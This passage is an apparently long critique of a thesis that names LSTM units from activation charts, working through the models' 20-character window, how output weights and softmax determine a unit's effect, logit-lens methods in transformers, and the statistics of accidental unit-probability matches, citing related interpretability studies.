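Grafeneder's names for the units may still be right. A chart of 100 characters is a reasonable way to come up with a name, and the next step would be to test the name by running the model on text chosen to disprove it. Her chart makes this difficult because it displays only text that the model has generated.

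### The 20-character limit

Grafeneder writes that the bracket patterns prove that the model can detect long-term dependencies, but her code tightly limits how long those dependencies can be.

Her models receive only a 20-character window at each step, and her printed code keeps the default setting, which clears the LSTM's memory between windows. Keras' *LSTM*, the reference page for the layer she used, confirms this default, as does *Deep Learning with Keras*, a Packt textbook she cites. *Stateful LSTM in Keras*, a guide by the developer of the Keract library, explains that an LSTM with this setting cannot find dependencies between separate input sequences.

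The model must therefore give the same probabilities whenever the last 20 characters are the same. Grafeneder does not state this, but it follows from the code if all four models ran with the settings she prints.

For example, a closing bracket would be a sensible next character after the first of these lines and a mistake after the second:

```
setTimeout(animationFrameCounter
var animationFrameCounter
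```

The last 20 characters of both lines are "nimationFrameCounter". The model therefore has to give ")" the same probability in both cases, however well it has learned JavaScript.

The limit may also explain a mistake in a line that the small JavaScript model wrote:

```
if (this._db.get$(`{this._dbaget);
```

Grafeneder gives this as an example of the model failing to close a bracket. The line opens two round brackets and closes one. When the model predicted the semicolon, its window began at "get", so the bracket after "if" had dropped out and the remaining round brackets were balanced. This doesn't explain why the model also left the curly bracket and the backtick open, since both were still in the window.

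She also offers two samples from the LaTeX model as evidence that it remembers important parts of the text over a longer range. In both samples, every pair of brackets that the model closes fits within the 20-character window. The widest pair encloses the 16 characters of `\rule{15mm}{0pt}`. The same sample then opens a curly bracket before the 27 characters of `\displaystyle\boldsymbol{b}` and continues into ordinary prose without closing it. One would expect this from a model with a 20-character window, although one case is weak evidence.

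A bracket that has left the window can still have an indirect effect through the text that came after it. Take the start of a JavaScript loop:

```
for (var i = 0; i < length; i++
```

The opening bracket is 26 characters before the end of the text inside the brackets, so it is outside the model's window. But "i++" is very often the last thing inside such brackets, and the model could learn to put ")" after it without any record of the opening bracket. A correct closing bracket after a long gap is therefore weak evidence of memory, even in a model with no window.

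The networks in the 2015 paper don't have this limit because they carry their state forward, so one of their units could follow a quotation for 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues used a counting model that looks back 20 characters as a baseline for what is possible without long-range memory. Grafeneder's models also look back 20 characters. Her bracket patterns are real dependencies between characters, but they are short.

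### From some units to every unit

Grafeneder reports that many of the units she clicked through followed no particular pattern. She warns that the patterns in other units are not always clear-cut, and that a unit active at one character may sometimes be active at others. She mostly ignored activations below 0.3.

The cut-off makes the charts easier to read, but it can make units look more specialised than they are. For example, a unit that reaches 0.6 at every "s" and 0.25 at every "e" looks like a unit for "s" alone. The lower activations may also matter to the predictions, because a unit's effect also depends on the weights connecting it to the rest of the network.

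Her conclusions go much further than these cautions allow. She writes that each unit specialises in certain tasks and that together the units produce text almost identical to the input data. The thesis has 17 charts of individual units, so it shows at most 17 of the four models' 4,530 units, or about 0.4%. She says she found many more patterns than she could show, but not how many, or how many units she looked at. Her claim about every unit also conflicts with her own report that many had no pattern. Those units may still be useful, but the charts don't show what they do.

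Grafeneder also concludes that better models have more specialised units, because she found more specific patterns in the large JavaScript model than in the small one. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the large model has 1,800 units and the small one has 492, so she had more than three times as many units in which to find a pattern. It is also unclear whether the large model is better. She prefers the text it writes, but its validation accuracy is 46%, compared with 50% for the small model. A fair test would search the same number of units in each model in the same way and report the share that match a specific pattern.

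After going through the LaTeX patterns, she writes that the model seems "really trustworthy" because its decisions follow patterns and are not random. Its test accuracy already shows that they aren't random. Choosing blindly among dozens of characters would be right only a few percent of the time at most, and the model is right 62% of the time. (She is oddly harsh about the Harry Potter model, which does slightly better on test text. A model with 66% accuracy, she writes, "will probably only guess".)

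A model can also follow a clear pattern and still be untrustworthy, as an earlier example in the thesis shows. A program that classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism was right 92.4% of the time on test data. The reason to distrust it was that it relied on the word "posting" in the email headers, which appeared in about a fifth of the training messages but in only two of those about Christianity.

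The training results are a better guide than the charts to how far the LaTeX model can be trusted. Units for "State" and "symbol" could exist in a model that has learned how LaTeX works or in one that has memorised much of a particular file. The model's loss was 0.55 on the training text and 1.68 on the validation text, which correspond to geometric average probabilities of 58% and 19% for the correct character. The validation loss had been rising since about the tenth of 50 passes.

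## What the network's arithmetic says about a unit and a probability

Grafeneder searched by eye for units whose activations change along with a probability. For a unit in the last layer, the trained network's output weights show more directly whether it affects the next prediction. The unit has one output weight for each character, and these weights determine exactly how the unit affects each logit.

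### From a unit to a logit

In a network like Karpathy's, the logit of a character $c$ is

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,h_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ in the last layer and $w_{ck}$ is that unit's output weight for the character $c$. The simpler formula earlier left out the bias $b_c$, which is a constant for each character.

The product $w_{ck}h_k$ is the unit's contribution to the logit. A unit with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 4 for ")" contributes 2. A unit with an activation of −0.9 and a weight of −3 contributes 2.7, so a red bar in Grafeneder's chart can represent a unit that makes ")" more likely.

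### From a logit to a probability

A character's probability also depends on the other characters' logits. If the activation of unit $k$ rises by a tiny amount $\delta$, the logit of character $c$ rises by $w_{ck}\delta$, so the softmax numerator, $e^{y_c}$, grows by a proportion of about $w_{ck}\delta$.

The total at the bottom of the fraction changes too. Each character's term in it grows by a proportion equal to that character's own weight times $\delta$. Since a term's share of the total is the character's probability, the total grows by $\delta$ times the average of the weights, with likely characters counting for more. The proportional change in $p_c$ is the growth of the top minus the growth of the bottom. Multiplying by $p_c$ and dividing by $\delta$ gives the sensitivity of the probability to the unit:

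$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h_k} = p_c\left(w_{ck} - \sum_j p_j\,w_{jk}\right)$$

A rise in the unit's activation therefore makes a character more likely only if the unit's weight for that character is above this average. For example, if a unit has a weight of 1 for ")" and 4 for ";", and their probabilities are 10% and 90%, the average weight is 3.7. A rise in the unit's activation then makes ")" less likely, even though its weight is positive and its logit goes up.

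The sensitivity also shrinks to almost nothing when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Near 0, the factor $p_c$ is tiny. Near 1, the character dominates the average, so the difference in the brackets is tiny. A line at the top of a chart can therefore stay almost flat while the logits change a lot. If "s" is at 99.5%, taking 2.7 off its logit only lowers it to 93%.

### Three units with identical bars

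Suppose a model with no biases has only three characters, "s", "t" and the space, and three units in its last layer. The units' output weights are (3, 1, 0) for "s" and (0, 1, 0) for both "t" and the space.

At one point in the text, all three activations are 0.9. The logit of "s" is then 2.7 + 0.9 + 0 = 3.6, the other two logits are 0.9, and the probability of "s" is 88%. At another point, all three are −0.5. The logit of "s" is then −2, the other two logits are −0.5, and the probability of "s" is 10%.

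On a chart the three units look identical. Each has tall green bars where "s" is likely and red bars where it is unlikely, so a viewer would have equally good grounds for calling any of them the "s" unit. The weights separate them. With all activations at 0.9:

| Unit | Weight for "s" | Weight for "t" and for space | Contribution to the logit of "s" | Sensitivity of p(s) | p(s) after setting the unit to zero |
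|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.31 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 88% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88% |

Only unit 1 makes "s" more likely than the other two characters. Without it, all three logits are 0.9 and each character gets a third of the probability. Unit 2 adds 0.9 to every logit, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so removing unit 2 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Unit 3 has no effect either, because the network multiplies its activation by zero.

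The sensitivity describes only small changes. A value of 0.31 means that raising unit 1 by 0.01 adds about 0.3 percentage points to the probability of "s". Setting the unit to zero lowers the probability by 55 points, while multiplying 0.31 by the unit's value of 0.9 predicts a drop of only 28. The estimate is too low because the sensitivity increases as the probability falls towards the middle of its range. Recalculating the softmax without the unit is a safer way to find the effect of removing it.

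### Units that matching bars would miss

A unit can strongly affect a character's probability even if its activation never follows the probability line. Suppose the model has a fourth unit with a weight of 4 for "s" and 0 for the other characters, and its activation stays at 0.5 throughout the text. It adds 2 to the logit of "s" everywhere, which raises the 88% to 98% and the 10% to 45%. Its bars are all the same height, so nobody looking for a match with the probability line would pick it. The unit works like a bias, so it helps explain why "s" is so likely overall but not why "s" is likelier in one place than in another.

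Units can also cancel one another. If two units with weights of 3 and −3 for "s" are added to the original three, and both have an activation of 0.9, their contributions sum to zero. Setting only the unit with the positive weight to zero lowers the probability of "s" from 88% to 33%, and setting only the other to zero raises it to 99%. Each unit therefore looks important on its own, even though setting both to zero leaves the probability at 88%.

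Activation charts can't show whether two units that move in opposite directions have the same effect on a character's probability. In Grafeneder's large JavaScript model, one unit rises during runs of spaces and another falls. If both are in the last layer, and the rising unit has a positive weight for the space while the falling unit has a negative one, both changes make a space more likely. If the weights have the same sign, one change makes a space more likely and the other makes it less likely.

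A unit can lower a character's probability without changing its logit. Suppose the original three units are at 0.9, and a fourth unit, also at 0.9, has a weight of 3 for "t" and 0 for "s" and the space. The logit of "s" stays at 3.6, but the logit of "t" rises to 3.6, so the probability of "s" drops from 88% to 48%.

### Units without output weights

Several of Grafeneder's best-looking examples, including unit 72 in the small JavaScript model and the LaTeX model's units for "s" and "State", are in the first of two layers, so they have no output weights linking them directly to characters. The activation of unit 72 instead passes through 984 weights to the three gates and the candidate value of each of the 246 units in the second layer.

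The effect of unit 72 on the probability of "s" therefore depends on the state of the second layer. Suppose unit 72 opens the output gate of a second-layer unit. If that unit's cell state is near zero, almost nothing reaches the logits. A strongly positive cell state might raise the logit of "s", in which case a strongly negative one would lower it. Backpropagation can calculate the sensitivity at any character, but the result can differ from one character to the next and even change sign.

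The output weights show only a last-layer unit's effect on the current prediction. The unit can also affect later predictions indirectly, because its activation feeds into the gates of its own layer at the next character. Unit 3 in the example has no effect on the current prediction, but it could still change the next one.

These weights also apply to the hidden state, so multiplying them by values from a cell-state chart can badly overestimate a unit's contribution. For example, the earlier bracket unit has an output gate of 0.1 and a weight of 5 for ")". It contributes only 0.38, but multiplying its weight by the value in a cell-state chart would give 3.8.

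### Twenty activations behind one bar

The output weights are more complicated in Grafeneder's models, where the flatten layer feeds all 20 positions to the output. For the small JavaScript model, the logit becomes

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_{i=1}^{20}\sum_{k=1}^{246} w_{cik}\,h_{ik}$$

where $i$ is the position. That makes 4,920 terms, of which a bar represents one. The LaTeX model has 6,000 terms, the Harry Potter model 10,920 and the large JavaScript model 12,000.

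A unit now has 20 output weights for each character, and these weights can differ. Suppose a unit's weight for ")" is 2 at the last position and −2 at the position before it. If its activation is 0.9 at both positions, the two terms cancel. If its activation rises from 0.1 to 0.9, they add up to 1.6. Their sum depends on how much the activation changed between the two positions, but a bar showing only the latest activation would be the same height in both cases.

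The flatten layer also lets the output layer count brackets across the window, so the LSTM does not have to store whether one is open. For example, a unit could respond only to the current character, going to 0.9 at "(", to −0.9 at ")" and to zero at every other character, with a weight of 2 for ")" at all 20 positions. An opening bracket would then add 1.8 to the logit of ")" for as long as it stays in the window. After a closing bracket, the two terms would cancel.

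If each bar shows the last position, this unit's bars are zero throughout the brackets, even though the unit raises the probability of ")" there. A viewer looking for a bracket unit would probably reject it in favour of one that stays high inside brackets, even if that one had weights near zero. It is unknown whether any of Grafeneder's units work like this, but her architecture makes it easy. Her bracket patterns are therefore weak evidence even for short-term memory in the LSTM layers.

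The sum has thousands of terms, so any one of them can easily be negligible. For example, a weight of 0.05 times an activation of 0.9 adds 0.045 to the sum, which moves a probability of 50% by about one percentage point. She also trained the network with dropout, which sets a random half of each LSTM layer's outputs to zero at every training step, so the network could not depend on any one of them. This may have spread the prediction across more units.

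### What a chart could add

The simplest improvement would be to print the selected unit's output weight for the selected character next to the bars. A viewer could then see that unit 3 has nothing to do with "s". For Grafeneder's models, the chart would need all 20 weights, so the bars should instead show the unit's contribution to the logit, summed over the 20 positions. Her file already contains the activations and lacks only the output weights, which Keras can export from the trained model. The program could also sort the last layer's units by their contributions.

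Plain contributions have a flaw, which unit 2 illustrates. Its contribution to "s" is 0.9, yet it has no effect. Adding the same constant to all of a unit's output weights never changes a probability, so the size of a single weight can mislead. Comparing two characters removes the problem. For characters $a$ and $b$,

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (b_a - b_b) + \sum_k (w_{ak} - w_{bk})\,h_k$$

This is exact for activations of any size because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. Unit 1 contributes 2.7 to the comparison of "s" with "t", which makes "s" about 15 times as likely as "t". Unit 2 contributes nothing. Viewers of Grafeneder's chart can already select several characters, so the chart could let them pick two and show which units make one more likely relative to the other.

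Researchers can also rank units without looking at output weights. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) isolate single cells from a trained LSTM, feed each one a sudden step or a sine wave, and measure how strongly its output responds. They take a large response as a sign that the cell contributes strongly to the network's decisions, and report that removing cells supports this for some of their measures. The method has the advantage of covering cells in every layer. But it measures how far an activation moves, not what the rest of the network does with it, so it would rank units 1, 2 and 3 equally if they responded identically to every test signal.

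### The same sum in larger models

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A final table of weights, the unembedding matrix, then turns this total into logits, as the output weights do in an LSTM. If we ignore a rescaling step before this matrix, each logit is a sum of contributions from the network's parts, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sets out. Calculating these contributions is called direct logit attribution.

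The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an earlier layer by the same unembedding matrix, as though the network ended there. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to a post on the forum LessWrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a twelve-layer model given the input "A B C A B". The lens might show "C" entering the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and ranking first by the last layer.

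The result of doing this with unit 72 would mean very little, even though the multiplication would work because both LSTM layers in that model have 246 units. The second layer computes a new list of values instead of adding to the first layer's output, so unit 72 in one layer and unit 72 in the other have only their number in common.

The method works better on transformers, but an earlier layer may still store information in a form that the unembedding matrix does not decode well. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the lens's failure at middle layers as well documented. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses only the last ten layers for this reason, and treats the readings as evidence of what can be decoded, not of causes. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a word that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear later. Information that the model uses may also never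 rank first.

Newer lenses are designed to correct for the mismatch. According to *MicroLens* (2026), the tuned lens learns a separate conversion for each layer, while the Jacobian lens uses the top layer's average sensitivity to the layer being read. The gain can be small. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a search for words suppressed from a model's output, the Jacobian lens found 25 words and the logit lens found 21 between 61% and 94% of the way through the network. In the early layers, the counts were 14 and 12, and each lens found words the other missed, which looks like noise.

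Direct logit attribution can be inexact in most transformers because they apply LayerNorm before the unembedding matrix. LayerNorm divides the running total by a measure of its spread, so removing one part changes the divisor and with it the contributions of all the other parts. Direct logit attribution holds the divisor fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 stretches of text. On average, the estimates were off by 49% of the size of the true direct effect. After they retrained the model to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero. The LSTMs of Karpathy and Grafeneder don't rescale before the output, so the sum is exact for their last layers.

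GPT-2 also has real counterparts of unit 2. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium, which have large weights and affect all the logits about equally. Such neurons would barely change the probabilities in an LSTM without LayerNorm, but in GPT-2 they can increase LayerNorm's divisor, which brings the logits closer together, much as a higher temperature does. In a version of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, replacing the neurons' activations with an average no longer affected the model's loss.

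An exact direct contribution can still be a poor guide to a part's importance, because later parts may amplify or cancel it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that cancellation can even make the direct score point in the wrong direction, and describes non-linear later layers as the most serious source of error for early parts of a network. First-layer LSTM units are a more extreme case, because all of their effect on the output passes through such a layer.

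*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics. In Phi, a Microsoft model, one attention head made the largest direct contribution of any part tested, at 2.89 in one type of problem and 3.99 in another, but removing it had almost no effect. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. Direct logit attribution consistently selected many more parts of the model than the task needed, and there was no obvious cutoff.

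Attribution that stops at the logits can also miss parts of the network that suppress an answer, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports of its own method. Contributions to logits also don't translate into fixed shares of a probability. If two units each add 2.7 to the lead of "s" over its two rivals, one after the other, the probability rises from 33% to 88% and then to 99%. Whichever unit is added first seems to account for 55 percentage points, and the other for 11. *IG-Lens* (2026) avoids this for the layers of a transformer by adding up sensitivities along a path through the network, so that the layers' shares sum to the full change in probability. A chart with a probability axis could use a similar calculation, though the size of each share would still depend on the chosen path.

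## What measurement over a whole text shows

A chart of 100 characters can suggest that a unit follows a pattern. Running the same model over millions of characters can show how often the pattern holds. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) did this in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, using an LSTM like the ones in Karpathy's blog post. The model had one layer of 256 units, and they trained it on 90% of the first 7 million characters of English Wikipedia.

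### The word unit

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez fed the training text back through the network and recorded, for each unit, the five places where its activation was strongest, whether positive or negative. They judged about 40 of the 256 units to have a meaningful pattern and describe three. One peaks at closing punctuation, and another peaks partway through words such as "concentra" and "introdu", where an ending like "-tion" or "-ction" is likely. The most interesting one, which they call the word unit, peaks at the ends of words.

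Five places per unit is still a small sample. All five places for the punctuation unit come right after a year, as in "in 1921." and "1936-1939)", so the unit may respond to the ends of dates rather than to punctuation in general.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez also plotted the word unit over the phrase "its daily paper) grew accordingly". The unit's activation often peaks on the last letter of a word, where a space becomes likely. Over the whole training set, however, the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability of a following space is only 0.08, on a scale from −1 to +1. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line relation between the two quantities accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in either one. Anyone who saw only the peaks in a combined chart would probably still conclude that the unit predicts spaces.

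They conclude that the unit more likely signals the end of a familiar sequence of letters than a coming space. This fits the plot, where the unit also peaks after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly", places where a word could have ended but didn't. It doesn't peak at the closing bracket after "paper", although a space should be very likely there.

A further experiment gives this some support. A second network was trained to mark the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words, using what the language model had learned. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false boundaries, was 68.9 out of 100 where the letters before the boundary could be a whole word, as in "drink+ing", but only 27.6 where they could not, as in "dis+like". The second network had access to all 256 units, though, so its scores can't be attributed to the word unit alone.

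The correlation of 0.08 is good evidence that the unit's activation doesn't rise and fall with the probability of a space, but the unit could still affect that probability. Suppose a space is certain after 170 of every 1,000 characters and impossible after the rest, and a unit switches on at only two of the 170. The correlation is about 0.10, even if the unit is entirely responsible for predicting the space in those two places. A unit that goes strongly positive before some spaces and strongly negative before others could have a correlation of zero.

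This network has only one LSTM layer, so the word unit's output weights would show whether a rise in the unit's activation makes a space more likely. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez don't report those weights.

They warn that other character-level models may have no word unit, because even a different random start can change how a network processes text. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) describes a way to check this by looking for neurons with similar patterns in several independently trained networks. The method assumes that if a property is important, single neurons will capture it in more than one network.

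### Memory without a unit

Karpathy and colleagues also measured what information their networks retain, without examining individual units. They compared the networks with an n-gram model that predicts each character from counts of what followed the previous 20 characters in the training text. The n-gram model's loss was 1.195 on *War and Peace* and 0.889 on the Linux kernel, compared with 1.08 and 0.84 for the best LSTMs.

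They call this weak evidence that the network uses information from more than 20 characters back. The counting model relies on a smoothing method designed for words, which may not suit characters, so the LSTM could have done better by making better use of the same 20 characters. On the novel, a longer context doesn't help the counting model. Its loss is 1.194 when it uses the previous seven characters and 1.195 when it uses the previous 20, probably because few 20-character sequences in the test text also occur in the training text.

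Their study of the closing brace in the kernel code is more convincing. They grouped the closing braces in the test text by distance from the matching opening brace, and averaged the probability each model assigned to "}" in each group. At distances up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better. Beyond that, the opening brace was outside the counting model's context, and that model's average stayed roughly flat. The LSTM's lead grew considerably up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank.

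This is strong evidence that the LSTM carries useful information across more than 20 characters, but the information need not be about the brace itself. Kernel code indents the lines inside a block, so a network that stored only the last line's indentation could also predict a "}" to some extent. The averages also cover only the places where a closing brace did follow. A model that assigned too much probability to braces in general would do well on these averages, although its overall loss would be higher.

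The same test would suit Grafeneder's models. If their input is only the previous 20 characters, their lead over a counting model should largely disappear when the opening bracket lies outside that input.

Karpathy and colleagues also counted how often the LSTM gave the right character a probability below 50%. For their best LSTM on *War and Peace*, this happened at 140,000 of 330,000 test characters, or 42%. For the smallest LSTM, which had about 1/26 as many parameters, it was 56%. The larger model therefore made 44,000 fewer of these errors. A model counting sequences of at most nine characters could also have avoided 36,000 of the errors that the larger model avoided, so most of the benefit of the extra size was in short-range prediction.

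Some of the remaining errors show a limit to the network's memory. If the LSTM failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appeared, it almost always failed on the same letters the second time. About 6% of the best model's errors were in words that had appeared earlier in the text, though this figure depends somewhat on the order in which the types of error were removed. Another 37% came right after a space, a quotation mark or a line break, where the model mostly has to guess a new word.

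None of these measurements shows which cells store the information. The results for the closing brace would look the same whether one cell stored it or 50 cells shared it.

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez similarly measured the probabilities their model gave to suffixes after invented words. The suffix "-ment", which attaches to verbs, was more than twice as likely after invented verbs such as "underspire" as after invented nouns or adjectives. Of the 19 suffixes, 11 (58%) were more likely after the right kind of word, though the researchers describe this as almost 70%.

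### Accidental matches

With a vocabulary of about 100 characters, Grafeneder's large JavaScript model gives a viewer 1,800 units to compare with about 100 probability lines, or about 180,000 pairs. Even if none of the pairs were related, a viewer who accepted any match that would occur by chance only 5% of the time would accept about 9,000 of them.

With 100 independent points, a correlation of about 0.20, positive or negative, passes this test. A viewer who searches all 1,800 units for the best match to the probability of "s" will typically find a correlation of about 0.35, even if no unit has anything to do with "s". Grafeneder judged her matches by eye, and her standard may have been much stricter than 5%, but she didn't state it, so nobody can work out how many accidental matches to expect.

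The 100 points in a chart are also far from independent. A unit that tracks brackets stays high for many characters in a row, and two smooth curves have so few separate rises and falls that they often line up by accident. A common approximation replaces the number of points $n$ with a smaller effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab}$$

Here $a$ is the correlation between the unit's activation and its own value one character earlier, and $b$ is the same for the probability. For a chart of 100 characters and a threshold of 0.20, this gives roughly:

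| Smoothness of the unit ($a$) | Smoothness of the probability ($b$) | Effective points | Unrelated pairs that pass | Out of 180,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 5% | 9,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 38 | 23% | 41,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | over 50% | over 90,000 |

Repetition reduces the number of useful points further. The Harry Potter model's loop "and the stairs " is 15 characters long. The model takes only the last 20 characters as input, so once the loop fills that window, the input repeats every 15 characters, and so do all the activations and probabilities. A chart of 100 characters of this text has only 15 different points, each shown six or seven times.

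The best remedy is to choose a unit on one text and test it on another. If the viewer tests only one candidate on the new text, the other 179,999 pairs no longer matter. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, likewise say that the data used to judge any explanation of a unit should not include the data used to create it.

Someone who has only one text can correct for the number of tests instead. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 180,000, which raises the required correlation for 100 independent points from 0.20 to about 0.49. This excludes nearly all accidental matches, but also many weaker real ones. Methods that control the false discovery rate are less strict. They are designed to keep accidental matches below a chosen share of accepted matches, such as 5%.

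A baseline with deliberately broken links is also useful, because it needs no formula for smoothness. The program slides each unit's whole series of activations along the text by a random distance and moves the part that runs off the end to the beginning. It then repeats the whole search and counts how many pairs pass, since any match in these data must be accidental. Sliding is better than shuffling the activations one by one, which destroys their smoothness and makes accidental matches look rarer than they are. The method works well on 100,000 characters but poorly on 100, where there are few different distances to choose from.

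On a very long text, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. Over the 6.3 million characters of Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's training text, the threshold for significance at the 5% level would be below 0.001 if the points were independent. Their correlation of 0.08 is about 100 times that threshold, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to support the claim that the unit follows the probability of a space.

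### Searching for units automatically

Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, replaced clicking through units with a program. The user writes each guess as a function that assigns each character a number, such as 1 inside the database keyword "SELECT" and 0 elsewhere. The program runs the model over a test set and scores every unit against every guess, using correlation or another measure.

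A user who writes a guess as a function has to be precise. For brackets, Sellam and colleagues give one function that is 1 from the opening bracket to the closing one, another that is 1 only at the two brackets, and a third that counts how deeply the brackets are nested. A person looking at a chart might call a unit that matches any of these a "bracket unit", although the three kinds of unit carry different information.

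Their main example, a character-level LSTM with 500 units, is close to Grafeneder's models. It reads 100 characters of a database query and predicts the next one, with 80% accuracy on new queries. They plotted four of its units over the start of a query. One seemed to dip at spaces, and another seemed to rise within "FROM" and "table". They call such observations "simply guesses on a small string".

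They also warn that scoring so many pairs produces false positives, and they suggest checking the results by changing the input. Suppose a unit scores highly for conjunctions such as "and" and "or". In the sentence "He watched Rick and Morty", the program replaces "and" with "or" in one copy and with "chicken" in another. If the unit responds to conjunctions, its activation should change more for "chicken" than for "or". Because the program can create combinations that ordinary text lacks, this check can distinguish between guesses about a unit that no amount of ordinary text could.

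Correlation can miss a relation that isn't a straight line. *Character Eyes* (Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein, 2019) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relation. The networks in the paper label words by part of speech and are not language models, but they read each word character by character with an LSTM of 128 units. For each unit, the program averages the absolute activation over each word and sorts the averages into 16 levels. The unit's score is the mutual information between the level and the word's part of speech.

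Pinter and colleagues did this for 24 languages and added up the scores of all units in each. The totals were 71.0 for Tamil, 16.0 for English and 8.4 for Hindi. They attribute the high totals to the way languages such as Tamil build words from clearly separate parts, which individual units can detect more easily.

Sample size could account for some of the difference. Mutual information calculated from a limited sample tends to be above zero even for unrelated quantities. With 16 levels and 11 parts of speech, a sample of 1,000 words could add as much as about 0.075 per unit, or almost 10 over 128 units. A smaller sample would add more, and the Tamil collection is much smaller than the Hindi one. Repeating the calculation with shuffled parts of speech would show how much of each total comes from the limited sample size.

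The result of any automatic search also depends on how it scores explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods on explanations they had deliberately made too narrow or too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed, including correlation and the overlap between places where the unit's activation is high and places that fit the explanation. Checking only a unit's strongest activations, a common method, failed because it can't detect explanations that are too broad.

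For example, suppose a unit is high at 100 of 10,000 characters. All 100 are an "s", and 95 of these come right after an "e". The text has 7,800 letters, 500 of them "s", and 120 cases of "s" after "e". (The numbers are invented.)

| Name for the unit | High places that fit the name | Fitting places where the unit is high | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any letter | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| "s" | 100% | 20% | 20% |
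| "s" after "e" | 95% | 79% | 76% |

Someone who looks only at the places where the unit's activation is high would prefer "s" to "s after e", and would have no reason to reject "any letter". The overlap is the number of places where the activation is high and the description fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It is clearly highest for "s after e". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez named their units from the strongest activations, so the names have this weakness, but their correlation for the word unit avoids it because it covers every character.

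Ranking units by importance also has problems. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) examined a common method in which researchers train a classifier to predict a grammatical property, such as tense, from a model's neurons. The researchers use the classifier to rank the neurons, then judge the ranking by how well the same classifier does with only the top ones, so a good classifier can make a bad ranking look good. In about half of the 156 cases Antverg and Belinkov tried, one classifier did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than another did with its own top-ranked ones, at least for some numbers of neurons.

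The classifiers were also trained on random labels for words. A classifier that does well on these must be memorising words, so its success with real labels is weaker evidence that the neurons represent the property. The classifier that was usually more accurate also memorised more.

Even a sound ranking may show only where the network stores information, not whether it uses that information. Antverg and Belinkov's simplest method, which ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, past and present tense, usually did worst in the classifier test. Yet it was the best at finding neurons that altered the model's output when their values were changed. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a 2018 survey by Belinkov and Glass, describes the same gap in machine translation. A classifier could read the correct tense from a model's internal values about 90%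 of the time, but the model's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time.

### The same unit on another text

A match that holds over a long text may still hold only for that kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora are questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia start with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from novels describe people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each source alone would suggest a clear name for the neuron, but the three names would have nothing in common.

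Across four collections of text, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per BERT neuron. They attribute this partly to the collections, each of which covers only a small part of the sentences that BERT can process. BERT also gives similar sentences similar internal values, so the sentences that activate a neuron most tend to resemble one another whether or not the neuron represents what they share.

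One study included two controls that studies of character-level models could copy, random mixtures of all the neurons and randomly chosen sentences. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top activations or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets (80%) for single neurons and in 27 of 33 sets (82%) for random mixtures, so single neurons looked no more meaningful than arbitrary combinations. The sets of randomly chosen sentences showed how readily people see patterns where there are none. Both people found a pattern in 14% of these sets, and one of the two did in a further 38%.

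Some relations did hold in both texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words become steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rises. For 5.9% of neuron-word pairs, the frequency changed steadily in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia sentences. Their figures for each text alone imply a rate of about 3% if the two texts were unrelated.

The BERT neurons in this study represent whole sentences, so the numbers don't apply directly to an LSTM that reads characters. But Grafeneder used text that models generated in the style of their own training data, and Kementchedjhieva and Lopez used only Wikipedia, so neither study shows whether the labels given to its units would still fit on another kind of text.

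More recent work assumes that a neuron can have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) studies neurons in three open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, collecting passages that strongly activate them from a million chatbot conversations and a large collection of web pages. It counts the distinct concepts linked to each neuron and scores how accurately an explanation predicts the neuron's activations. Combining two sources reduces dependence on either one, although the passages with the highest activations could still all come from the same source. Keeping a separate list of passages for each source, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, would make this visible.

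## What happens when a unit is changed

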